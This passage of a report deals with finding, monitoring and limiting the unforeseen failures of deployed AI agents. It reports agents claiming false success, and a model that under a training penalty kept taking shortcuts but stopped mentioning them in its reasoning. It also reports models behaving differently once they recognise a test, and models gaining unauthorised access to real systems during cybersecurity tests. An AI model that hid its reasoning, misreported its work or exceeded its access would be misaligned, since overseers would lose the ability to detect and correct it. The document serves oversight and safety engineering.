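With 25 or 50 encounters, the supposed upper bound was too low almost half the time. With 100 encounters it held in 89% of samples, but mostly because users had already met all 20 bugs in about 89% of them, which left nothing to underestimate. In the remaining samples, at least one bug was missing, so the true unseen mass was 5% or more, and the estimate was almost always too low. To reach 5%, it would have needed five bugs that occurred once, and the average was 0.6.

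The paper acknowledges that the estimate is noisy and suggests adding a margin for sampling error. A developer who wants a real upper bound has to add this margin, which will be large for small samples.

The paper also deals with defects hidden behind other defects, such as a fault in a settings page that nobody can open because the link to it crashes. Users can meet the second defect only by getting past the first, so f1/n need not count the second separately while the first remains. But the estimate applies only to the software as it stands, because repairing the link makes everything behind it reachable. Similarly, if an agent keeps stopping because it lacks a permission, granting the permission fixes a known failure and exposes whatever the agent does next.

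### Does the list ever stop growing?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, published in May, offer a more hopeful view. They accept that no finite list could cover every failure of language models across all possible uses. But an operator runs a model in one setting, which they call a deployment patch, with fixed tasks, data formats, users, information sources, policies and standards of success over a fixed period. Within such a patch, they propose that the number of recurring failure modes discovered after T failures is at most

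A + σ ln T

until it reaches a ceiling set by the patch. A and σ are constants for that patch, and ln is the natural logarithm. They use 1.85 as a cautious value for σ. At that value, ten times as many failures would add at most about four modes to the list.

The alternative is a power law, in which the number of modes grows as T^b, with b between 0 and 1. Jung and Na found that the number of problems their judges reported grew as the number of judges to the power 0.69. The two laws give very different forecasts for an operator who has sorted 500 failures into 20 kinds. If the list grows by σ ln T, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about σ/T, or 0.4%. If it grows as T^0.69, the chance is about 0.69 × 20/500, or 2.8%.

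The evidence for logarithmic growth is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted σ to the final sizes of published lists, which have roughly 8 to 20 categories drawn from about 10,000 to 300,000 failures. The lists may be short simply because people prefer short lists. Arbuzov and colleagues say that these sizes are endpoints, not discovery curves. The decisive test would plot the number of modes found in larger and larger samples of failures from one patch, but they knew of no such plot for any list of language-model errors. They also describe the idea as untested on agents.

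In October, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) came close to running the missing test in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They applied 26 detailed labels to 3,211 failed debates between AI agents, then counted how many of the labels appeared in smaller random samples. Samples of 50 debates contained 80.8% of the labels on average, samples of 500 contained 95.4% and samples of 2,000 contained 99.2%.

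The curve had to end at 100% because the researchers had built the labels from the same debates, so it doesn't show that the list has nearly stopped growing. Good-Turing can't be used on a closed list like this one. The researchers had also told the model that consolidated the labels not to keep tiny one-off ones, which removed the information the method needs. Only one label, sycophancy, occurred in a single debate, so f1/n would be 1/3,211, or about 0.03%. Yet when people described 200 of the failed debates in their own words, 6.6% of the errors they identified fitted none of the detailed labels. The two percentages have different units, but that can't explain such a large gap.

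### When two failures count as the same kind

Failures don't come sorted into kinds the way beetles come sorted into species. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which describes a tool that builds lists of agent failures, states that there is no hidden true taxonomy to recover. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the failures, and both estimates depend heavily on that choice.

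In the example of 2,000 sessions, a second analyst might merge the 14 one-off kinds into seven that each occurred twice. A third might keep those 14 but split each of the original seven kinds that occurred twice into two one-off kinds. That would make f2 zero, in which case Chao1 uses the variant S + f1(f1 − 1)/2.

| Analyst | S | f1 | f2 | Unseen mass | Minimum number of kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
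| Second (merges) | 53 | 0 | 14 | 0% | 53 |
| First | 60 | 14 | 7 | 0.7% | 74 |
| Third (splits) | 67 | 28 | 0 | 1.4% | 445 |

All three are looking at the same sessions.

Estimates from real data vary just as much with how finely cases are grouped. When Jung and Na changed how similar two problems had to be to count as one, their exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. Pal and colleagues sorted readings from wearable sensors into 14 activities, then 44 combinations of activity and sensor angle, then 78 combinations that also included intensity. Each finer grouping increased the estimated share of real use for which there was too little data.

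*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,244 agent failures from 22 combinations of model and software and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. At σ = 1.85 and A = 0, the logarithmic formula would allow about 13 modes. The comparison isn't quite fair to Arbuzov and colleagues, because *ProbeAgent* covered ten benchmarks rather than one patch and deliberately searched for new failures. But much of the difference must come from what counts as a mode. *ProbeAgent* lists "Stops after computing without delivering the required file" as a mode, while a broader list might put it under "incomplete work".

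An operator can at least define kinds of failure in a useful and consistent way. One sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same repair would prevent both. ProbeAgent does something similar by comparing causes and corrections as well as outcomes. The operator should fix the rule before counting, apply it to every session and have a second person classify some of them independently. Analysts must also be free to add kinds. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compared an open-ended automated method with a closed list that experts had built from about 500 agent runs per benchmark. The automated method found patterns that didn't fit any category on the experts' list, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

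### Real use and a stable agent

The sample must also come from the agent's real work. Red-team results don't qualify, because testers choose what to attempt. Incident databases and bug trackers don't qualify either, because they usually record each problem once, however often it occurs. Nearly every kind of failure would then appear only once in the sample, and the estimated unseen mass would approach 100%. The Kiro team's shared tracker, for example, usefully avoids duplicate tickets but loses the count of how often each problem occurred.

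The observations should also be independent, but sessions during an outage are not. If a failure occurs only when a certain network link is down, a sample will contain either no cases of it or dozens, and almost never exactly one. The number of kinds seen exactly once therefore doesn't indicate that such failures remain unseen. Counting incidents instead of sessions reduces this problem but leaves a much smaller sample.

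It is also hard to keep an agent unchanged for long enough. Its provider may update the model, its operator may rewrite the instructions, and some agents change without either. The Kiro team's triage agent changes with each stored correction, so any two of its sessions may, strictly speaking, come from different systems. An estimate made for an agent one month may therefore be of little use the next.

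These two requirements conflict. A service with a million sessions a month produces 2,000 in about an hour and a half. The agent will probably stay the same during that time, but the period may be quiet. A sample spread over a year would include outages, holidays and peak loads, but probably also several versions of the model. The operator can stratify the sample by drawing some sessions from each known condition and weighting them by how common that condition is, which helps with conditions the operator can name.

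### The nearest applications to agents

No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing or Chao1 to the kinds of failure that AI agents show in real use, but researchers have applied these methods to related problems. For example, *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) uses 15 answers from a language model to estimate how many different meanings its answers would have if someone kept repeating the same question.

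The closest work on agents estimates how many actions are missing from their logs, not how many kinds of failure remain unseen. It uses capture-recapture, another method from ecology. If biologists mark 100 fish in a lake and later find marks on 20 of the next 100 they catch, the lake probably holds about 500. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses two incomplete records of an agent's actions as the two catches. These are the telemetry (the messages that software sends as it works) and the final state of the system. If 180 actions appear in both, 120 only in the telemetry and 15 only in the final state, then about 15 × 120/180 = 10 appear in neither.

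Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down the programs relaying the telemetry partway through. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in no record. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults, and counting all of them as misses gives 269 of 300. When the estimate used two telemetry logs and ignored the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs had lost the same actions.

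Such an estimate can go wrong without any sign of trouble. In other tests, Theodoro simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time but was hardly any wider than before, so an operator would have seen a precise, normal-looking result. Theodoro concludes that the conditions have to be checked by reviewing how the system is built, because their failure doesn't show in the estimate.

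The same caution applies to Good-Turing, which gives a plausible percentage even if the sample was not representative. Unrecorded actions make the problem worse, because nobody can classify them. But an operator can test a Good-Turing forecast with little effort, using sessions it has not yet classified. After the first 2,000 sessions, the estimate of 0.7% implies that about seven of the next 1,000 will show a new kind of behaviour. If analysts applying the same rule find 40, the sample was unrepresentative, the agent has changed, or the analysts have begun to divide kinds more finely.

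## Monitoring: finding new behaviours in operation

Some behaviours will appear for the first time in service, however carefully an operator prepares. Monitoring means recording and examining what a system does in operation, so that people notice failures and new behaviour early. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute names critical national infrastructure as one setting where monitorability matters, but warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits.

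The operator records every session. Software then selects the suspicious ones for people to review, and engineers turn each confirmed problem into a new test or constraint.

### What to record

Suppose the cloud-repair agent gets a ticket asking it to clean up "the old payments environment". It reads some logs, deletes an environment and closes the ticket. To judge later whether the deletion was right, a reviewer needs the instructions and everything else in the agent's context, each tool call with its arguments, the resulting changes to the system, and the outcome for customers. The tool calls alone would show the deletion, but not whether the ticket named the wrong environment or whether anyone was using the deleted one.

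The record of changes should come from the cloud platform's own logs, since the agent's reports can be wrong. Problems are often discovered late. A customer may take a week to notice missing data, so the operator has to keep records for longer than that and give each session an identifier that links it to later complaints and repairs. It also helps to record which versions of the model and its instructions were running, since a behaviour that first appears the day after an update probably comes from the update.

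### Selecting sessions to review

Rules suit failures that someone has already thought of. For example, an operator could raise an alarm whenever the agent deletes an environment that has served traffic in the past hour. Such a rule takes very little computation, and it catches the deletion however the agent carries it out, because it tests only the result. But no rule will flag an agent that closes tickets without checking its repairs if nobody has thought of that failure.

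Anomaly detection looks for sessions that differ from normal ones. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a program that identifies stable units in an agent's normal behaviour and checks whether new runs meet each unit's conditions. For the repair agent, a stable unit might be "read the traffic figures, then delete", with the condition that traffic is zero. On a test collection made for the project, the program had higher overall accuracy than five general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

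Standard anomaly detectors do worse with agents. A common kind converts each session's text into numbers that represent its meaning, then flags sessions whose numbers are unusual. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that this is ineffective because it loses the context and structure of a plan. For example, "check the backup, then delete" and "delete, then check the backup" contain the same words, but only the first is safe. The paper's detector processes the steps in order and is over 17 times faster than asking a language model to judge each run.

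Clustering software groups similar sessions, so that an analyst can read a few from each group instead of thousands. A small group that didn't exist last month may show a new behaviour, or may just come from a new customer with unusual tickets. More seriously, both clustering and anomaly detection can miss a failure that is common. If the agent has always closed tickets without checking its repairs, those sessions will look typical.

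A second model can read a session and judge whether anything went wrong, even if no rule describes the problem. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes doing this during the run. When the checker finds an abnormal step, the software halts the agent before its next step and returns it to the point of the error, which avoids restarting the task. General-purpose models struggled to tell abnormal runs from normal ones, so the researchers trained a specialised checker, which did better. They made the abnormal runs by altering correct ones, so the results cover errors that somebody knew how to create. Unfamiliar errors could be harder to spot.

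### Why most alarms are false

When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If one session in 10,000 contains a fault, a detector that catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions will raise about 100 false alarms for each fault it catches. In a million sessions, it would catch 99 of the 100 faults and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal sessions.

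At five minutes each, reviewing every alarm would take about 840 hours, or more than five people's working time for a month. Reviewers who have just dismissed 100 false alarms are also more likely to dismiss a real one. Catching the last 1% of faults would hardly change the ratio of false alarms to true ones. To bring that ratio down to one to one, the operator would have to cut the share of normal sessions flagged from 1% to about 0.01%.

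A second, more careful check on each alarm can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. If the check confirms 95% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones, people receive about 94 true alarms and 200 false ones, which a small team could handle. This assumes that the detector and the check make errors independently. If the cause of a false alarm also leads the check to confirm it half the time, people receive about 5,000 false alarms.

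*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives measured rates for one common failure, "false success", where an agent reports completing a task it hasn't completed. The researchers used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, to compare two ways of choosing runs for people to review. One was a small statistical program that looks for patterns of words, and the other was a language model acting as a judge. The strongest judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column shows what an operator would find by choosing runs at random.

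| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by the small program | Found by the strongest model judge | Found by random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 10% |

The judge was barely better than chance, and may have been no better, since its 95% confidence interval at the 10% flag rate runs from 8% to 17%. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and newer models may judge better, but the result is a good reason to test a model before trusting it as a monitor. The small program was also 3,364 times faster. Each method caught some failures that the other missed.

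Half of the runs that the small program flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms. That is tolerable only because the failure was so common. The figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If the failure had occurred once in 10,000 runs and the program had performed just as well, it would have raised about 750 false alarms for each true one. The program had also been trained to recognise this particular failure, so its results are weak evidence about whether it could find kinds of failure that nobody has named.

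### Monitoring in layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a working system for monitoring the company's own agents. Its four automated layers are activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Human responders come after these. An activation probe is a small program that checks for a particular pattern in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Probes take little enough computation to run on nearly everything, but an investigating agent is much slower and suits the few cases that look serious.

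OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and red-teams the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic tests, but a developer can tune a monitor to them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's claim that its present monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted security staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight, and a day's warning is less useful if staff receive hundreds of false warnings the same day.

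Missed failures are harder to count than false alarms. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for coding agents that passes only suspicious interactions to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor missed in real traffic. People would have to search the vast number of unflagged interactions to find them. Testers can instead plant known faults and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures detection only for the kinds of fault they plant.

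A monitor also has to be running wherever the agents are. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect an agent operating outside its authority, and are themselves trustworthy. A monitor that covers 80% of sessions and catches 90% of the faults in them catches 72% of faults overall, and fewer if the uncovered sessions are the unusual ones.

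### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes spot a problem before any tool call. This works only if the reasoning includes the relevant information. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, meaning ways to earn a good score without properly doing the task. Its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

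Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose, by 26%. If actual shortcuts rose in proportion, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, while the number openly mentioned in the reasoning fell from 888 to about 801. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would then have seen about 10% fewer shortcuts when the total had increased.

This was one small training run, not part of any released model. In a similar Google run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If an operator penalises an agent for troubling statements, the agent may stop making them but continue the behaviour, which makes the behaviour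 harder to detect.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI considers the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

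*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows how to translate a language model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which favours descriptions that retain a lot of information. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but by the researchers' measures they became more informative as training went on.

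Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other techniques. This matters for red-teaming because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in operation.

In December 2026, Lindsey said that tools of this kind support monitors Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools also need access to the model's internals, so a utility that rents a model has to depend on the provider's monitoring or on records of what its agent did.

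### From a finding to a test or constraint

When a reviewer confirms a new behaviour, such as the repair agent closing tickets without checking its repairs, the operator should first search old records for the same pattern. This shows roughly how often it happens and whether it began with an update. Engineers can then reproduce it in a copy of the system and add it to the tests that every new version must pass. If possible, they also enforce a constraint outside the agent. For example, the ticketing software could keep a ticket open until the service passes a health check. Finally, they add the failure to the hazard analysis and write a monitoring rule for it, so that reviewers don't have to discover it again.

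An incident can have several causes that each need a separate fix. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor's test environment, which should have been isolated, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Isolating the test environment would prevent a repeat there, but it wouldn't change how the same models behave when they have internet access for legitimate reasons.

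### Shadow operation and staged rollout

Every repair changes the system, so each new version needs its own trial. In shadow operation, an agent receives live alarms and logs and proposes actions, but nobody carries them out. A program between the agent and the platform lets the agent read data, but records and blocks any call that would change something. Analysts compare the proposals with what the on-call engineer did. When the two differ, the agent may still be right, because more than one repair can work and engineers make mistakes.

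This gives realistic inputs at little risk. But like replaying old tickets, it mainly tests the agent's first change, so it can't show whether the agent would have recovered from a mistake or made it worse. The Kiro team's triage agent works similarly, except that people act on its advice.

In a staged rollout, the agent acts for real on a small share of the work, and the operator increases that share if nothing goes wrong. A service with a million sessions a month might start with 1% of them, or about 330 a day. A fault that occurs in one session in 100 would then appear about three times on the first day, compared with 330 times at full scale. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 3% chance of appearing on the first day and about a 63% chance over a month. Staged rollout therefore limits the damage from common faults but is much less effective at finding rare ones.

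The early sessions should be a fair sample of the work, because an agent that handles only easy tickets will look safer than it is. Its permissions should also be limited, because even one session in 100 can cause an outage for every customer if the agent is allowed to change a shared traffic controller.

Developers do something similar when their own staff use a model before its release. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, describes how OpenAI noticed problems while employees were using an unreleased model and took it down for further testing, although they liked it and losing it slowed their work. He welcomes the decision but warns that fixing one problem after another creates a "time bomb". Google's shortcut figures lend this warning some support, because repairs that remove only the visible signs of a problem make the remaining cases harder to find. Repairs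 that limit what an agent can do, such as removing its permission to delete databases, don't have this drawback.

### Learning from other organisations

An operator can also learn from failures elsewhere. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports and groups reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news coverage. It distinguishes incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm was plausible. Its software labelled *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* a hazard because the article contained warnings but mentioned no harm. The label depends on what journalists wrote, so two articles about the same event could be labelled differently.

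Near misses are useful because they reveal a failure before it does damage, and there are usually more of them than accidents. The aviation industry has collected them for decades through confidential reporting schemes. The AI industry has nothing comparable, although some developers now publish their own cases. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October 2026 with examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. The examples show what can happen, but because Anthropic chose them, they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

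More reporting creates more work for whoever has to read the reports. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, note that the OECD monitor's count rose from about 20 incidents a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. Their simulation, first published in January 2025, modelled a supervisor that could handle only half of the work it received. Each month the supervisor received an average of 25 reports from the public, 12 from organised testing events and five from experts. They ran the simulation 100 times for each of four supervision policies. In the table below, the units are arbitrary and the last column is the average damage divided by the average effort.

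| Which reports the supervisor handled | Average potential damage | Average effort per report | Damage addressed per unit of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| At random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| High priority, but varied in kind | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Putting the highest-priority problems first more than doubled the damage addressed for the same effort. Requiring variety reduced that benefit by about 5%, a small loss for seeing more kinds of problem.

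Cebrian and colleagues then added feedback to the simulation. If a supervisor ignores a group's reports, that group sends fewer, and the neglected problems become more common again. Over time, experts reported more and the public reported less, while problems with user experience and content moderation returned. The researchers had assumed that expert reports describe more severe risks, so part of this result follows from that assumption. The mechanism is still plausible inside a company, where an engineer who reports strange agent behaviour and hears nothing back will probably stop reporting it.

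The simulation also gives every report a severity score on arrival. This assumption is least realistic for unanticipated behaviour, because nobody knows how serious it is until they have investigated it. A team that handles only high-scoring reports could leave a new kind of failure in the queue indefinitely.

### Reporting duties

The reports required by law mainly cover severe events. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used to run electricity, water and critical digital infrastructure. These providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident, but only two days if it disrupts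 infrastructure. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure systems.

Many infrastructure operators have a broader duty under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which member states apply through national law. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It defines such incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so most database deletions would not qualify. A deletion that engineers reverse from a backup also may not count as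 irreversible under the AI Act. None of these laws requires operators or developers to report near misses.

Most of these deadlines also start only when a company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the six weeks or more that passed before OpenAI discovered the Medicare portal breach.

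## Why the lists stay incomplete and what operators can do about it

An operator that used every method described so far would still have an incomplete list of its agent's failures. The agent keeps changing, tests can't measure very low failure rates, nobody can check every input a model might receive, and the people who know the model rarely know the system it runs in. Each of these problems has a partial remedy. Operators can also limit the harm from behaviours that nobody has listed.

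### When the system changes

A list of failures describes one combination of model, instructions, tools and host system, and operators and their suppliers update all four. Suppose the cloud-repair agent's model changes four times a year, its tools monthly, its instructions weekly and its host system every working day. That makes about 318 changes a year.

Arbuzov and colleagues expect a list to stop growing only while its setting stays fixed. If something such as the tasks or information sources changes enough to alter which failures can occur, the operator has a new list to discover. They also assume, but do not prove, that the list in a fixed setting is finite. Even if it is, at their cautious value for the rate of discovery, finding five more kinds of failure would take at least 15 times as many observed failures. Finding ten more would take about 220 times as many, and few settings will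 stay fixed long enough for that.

The best remedy is to prevent unplanned changes and retest after planned ones. An operator can often pin a model, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of the provider's current one. It can also track versions of the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. If a new version causes problems, the operator can return to the old one, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

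A pinned model keeps its known flaws, and when the provider eventually withdraws it, the operator faces one large change instead of several small ones. Retesting also takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, bounding a failure rate at one in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure, so repeating them after all 318 changes would take 954,000 tests a year. An operator can save effort by running the full set only after large changes, but it's hard to tell which changes are large. The directorate warns that agents choose a tool more often when its description is persuasive, so a supplier could change what an agent does just by rewording a tool's description.

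### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers often require the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years for a single system.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* about a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once every ten billion hours, which is about 1.14 million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once.

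Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In data that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. At that rate of improvement, it would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years because that fault would so rarely cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding systems, but its writers recognise that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

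Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is only 1.32 years. Testing one decision by an agent might take a minute, which would raise the wait to about 790 years. But agents are easy to copy, and testing 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to less than ten months. It would be harder to invent more than 400 million realistic situations and judge the results almost without error.

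Most operators don't need the reliability required of aircraft, though. An operator that could accept one serious failure every ten years would need about 30 years of failure-free operation to be 95% confident of meeting that target. A hundred identical deployments could accumulate that much operation in under four months, provided the agent and the mix of tasks stayed the same.

To establish lower rates, operators have to combine testing with evidence about the design and limits on damage. Suppose tests show that an agent attempts a harmful deletion in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, and a separate program blocks all but one in 1,000 of these attempts. If the agent and the blocking program fail independently, fewer than one task in a million will end in a harmful deletion. If engineers can restore the data from backups 99 times in 100, fewer than one task in 100 million will cause a permanent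 loss. An operator could establish the first figure with about 3,000 tests with no such attempt, but would need separate evidence for the other two.

Butler and Finelli object to the assumption of independence. Two programs can fail on the same difficult input even if different teams wrote them, and testing whether they fail independently would again take far too long. Expert analysis isn't a safe substitute for testing either. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents "are so often wrong". Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, writes that testing beforehand can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for systems such as avionics.

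A longer test also has to resemble real service. The directorate and its partners warn that current tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. They recommend varying the timing of tests and whether other agents are present. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a long series of clean results may not carry over to real use. A limit enforced outside the model works the same way whether or not the model recognises a test.

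### Why nobody can check the whole model

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far developers can in general replace testing with proofs that an agent never does certain things. The theorem covers any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack, such as "never deletes a live environment". No algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has such a property.

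No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a live environment. Suppose one could. Take any program P that can't delete environments, and write a new program that runs P and then deletes a live environment if P finishes. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

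Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a deployed model. The theorem is about methods that have to work for all programs, including those with unlimited memory. A deployed model is one program with a maximum input length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, someone could try every input and record every output the model might produce. The same is true of an agent if its memory and number of steps have fixed limits.

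There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, an input of only 16 tokens (about a dozen English words) could take 10^80 forms, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that reads logs could easily receive an input of 100,000 tokens, which could take 10^500,000 forms.

This count doesn't rule out a proof, because a proof can cover many inputs at once. But it is hard to say exactly what the proof should establish. Whether the command "delete env-7" is a mistake depends on who is using env-7 at that moment, and nobody can determine that by studying the model.

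Operators can prove properties of the permitted actions instead. Suppose a small program, the gate, receives every request from the cloud-repair agent. It allows a deletion only if the environment has no traffic and at least two copies of its data exist elsewhere. With three possible actions and four yes-or-no facts about the environment, the gate has 3 × 16 = 48 cases, and an engineer could check them all in an afternoon. The result holds regardless of why the agent made the request. Doshi and colleagues' enforcement tiers work on the same principle.

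The proof still depends on correct information. If the traffic figures are wrong, the gate may allow a harmful deletion. A customer could also start using the environment just after the gate has checked it, so the platform should block new traffic before the check begins. The gate also can't prevent harms that its rules don't cover. For instance, an agent could obey every rule about deletion and still restart the same server all night.

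### Haste and divided knowledge

Many operators have little incentive to wait for better evidence. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes how essential sectors used to adopt technology through a predictable cycle of planning, procurement, testing and gradual integration. Competition and the promise of greater efficiency are pushing them to adopt AI faster. An operator that delays adoption is at a disadvantage immediately, while much of the harm from a rare disaster would fall on its customers and other sectors.

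The knowledge needed to list an agent's failures is also split between its developer and its operator. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what it changed in the latest version. The operator knows what the agent's tools can reach, which unwritten rules keep old systems running and what happened after each action. Neither has much reason to share this knowledge, because a developer that publishes its model's failures may lose sales to a less candid rival, and an operator that reports a near miss may attract regulators' attention.

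Good security practice makes sharing harder still. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators of industrial plants to protect network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information, because attackers could use them. They also advise against giving sensitive data to AI models hosted by outside companies. But a developer would need much of this information to work out how its model could cause harm in a particular plant.

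Contracts can help operators make their lists more complete. The agencies want operators to require suppliers to explain where their products contain AI and where the models run, and to let operators disable AI features. A supplier should also notify its customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This notification duty is the most useful for enumeration because ordinary security notices cover flaws that attackers could exploit, not an agent's tendency to make bad repairs. A large utility may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small water company that rents a model on standard terms probably can't.

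### Limiting behaviours that nobody has listed

A cap on damage works even for behaviours nobody has thought of. In an earlier example, an operator estimated that 0.7% of sessions, or about 7,000 a month, would show a kind of behaviour it had never seen. Suppose the worst thing the agent can do in one session is interrupt one customer's service for ten minutes. Those sessions would then cause at most about 1,170 hours of interruptions a month, whatever the new behaviours turn out to be. If a single session could take down the service for every customer, the 0.7% estimate would offer little reassurance.

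Narrow permissions can block harmful actions that the operator didn't foresee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and, for that purpose, has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. An agent that could write only to the folders it had to patch would have been unable to delete them.

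The agencies also recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Stray keys like the one in the PocketOS deletion would then be much less useful to an agent. They also recommend checking permissions at every action instead of once at start-up, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. Limiting the rate of actions helps too, since an agent allowed to delete one unused environment an hour can do less harm than one allowed to delete a hundred. But narrow permissions sometimes block the right repair.

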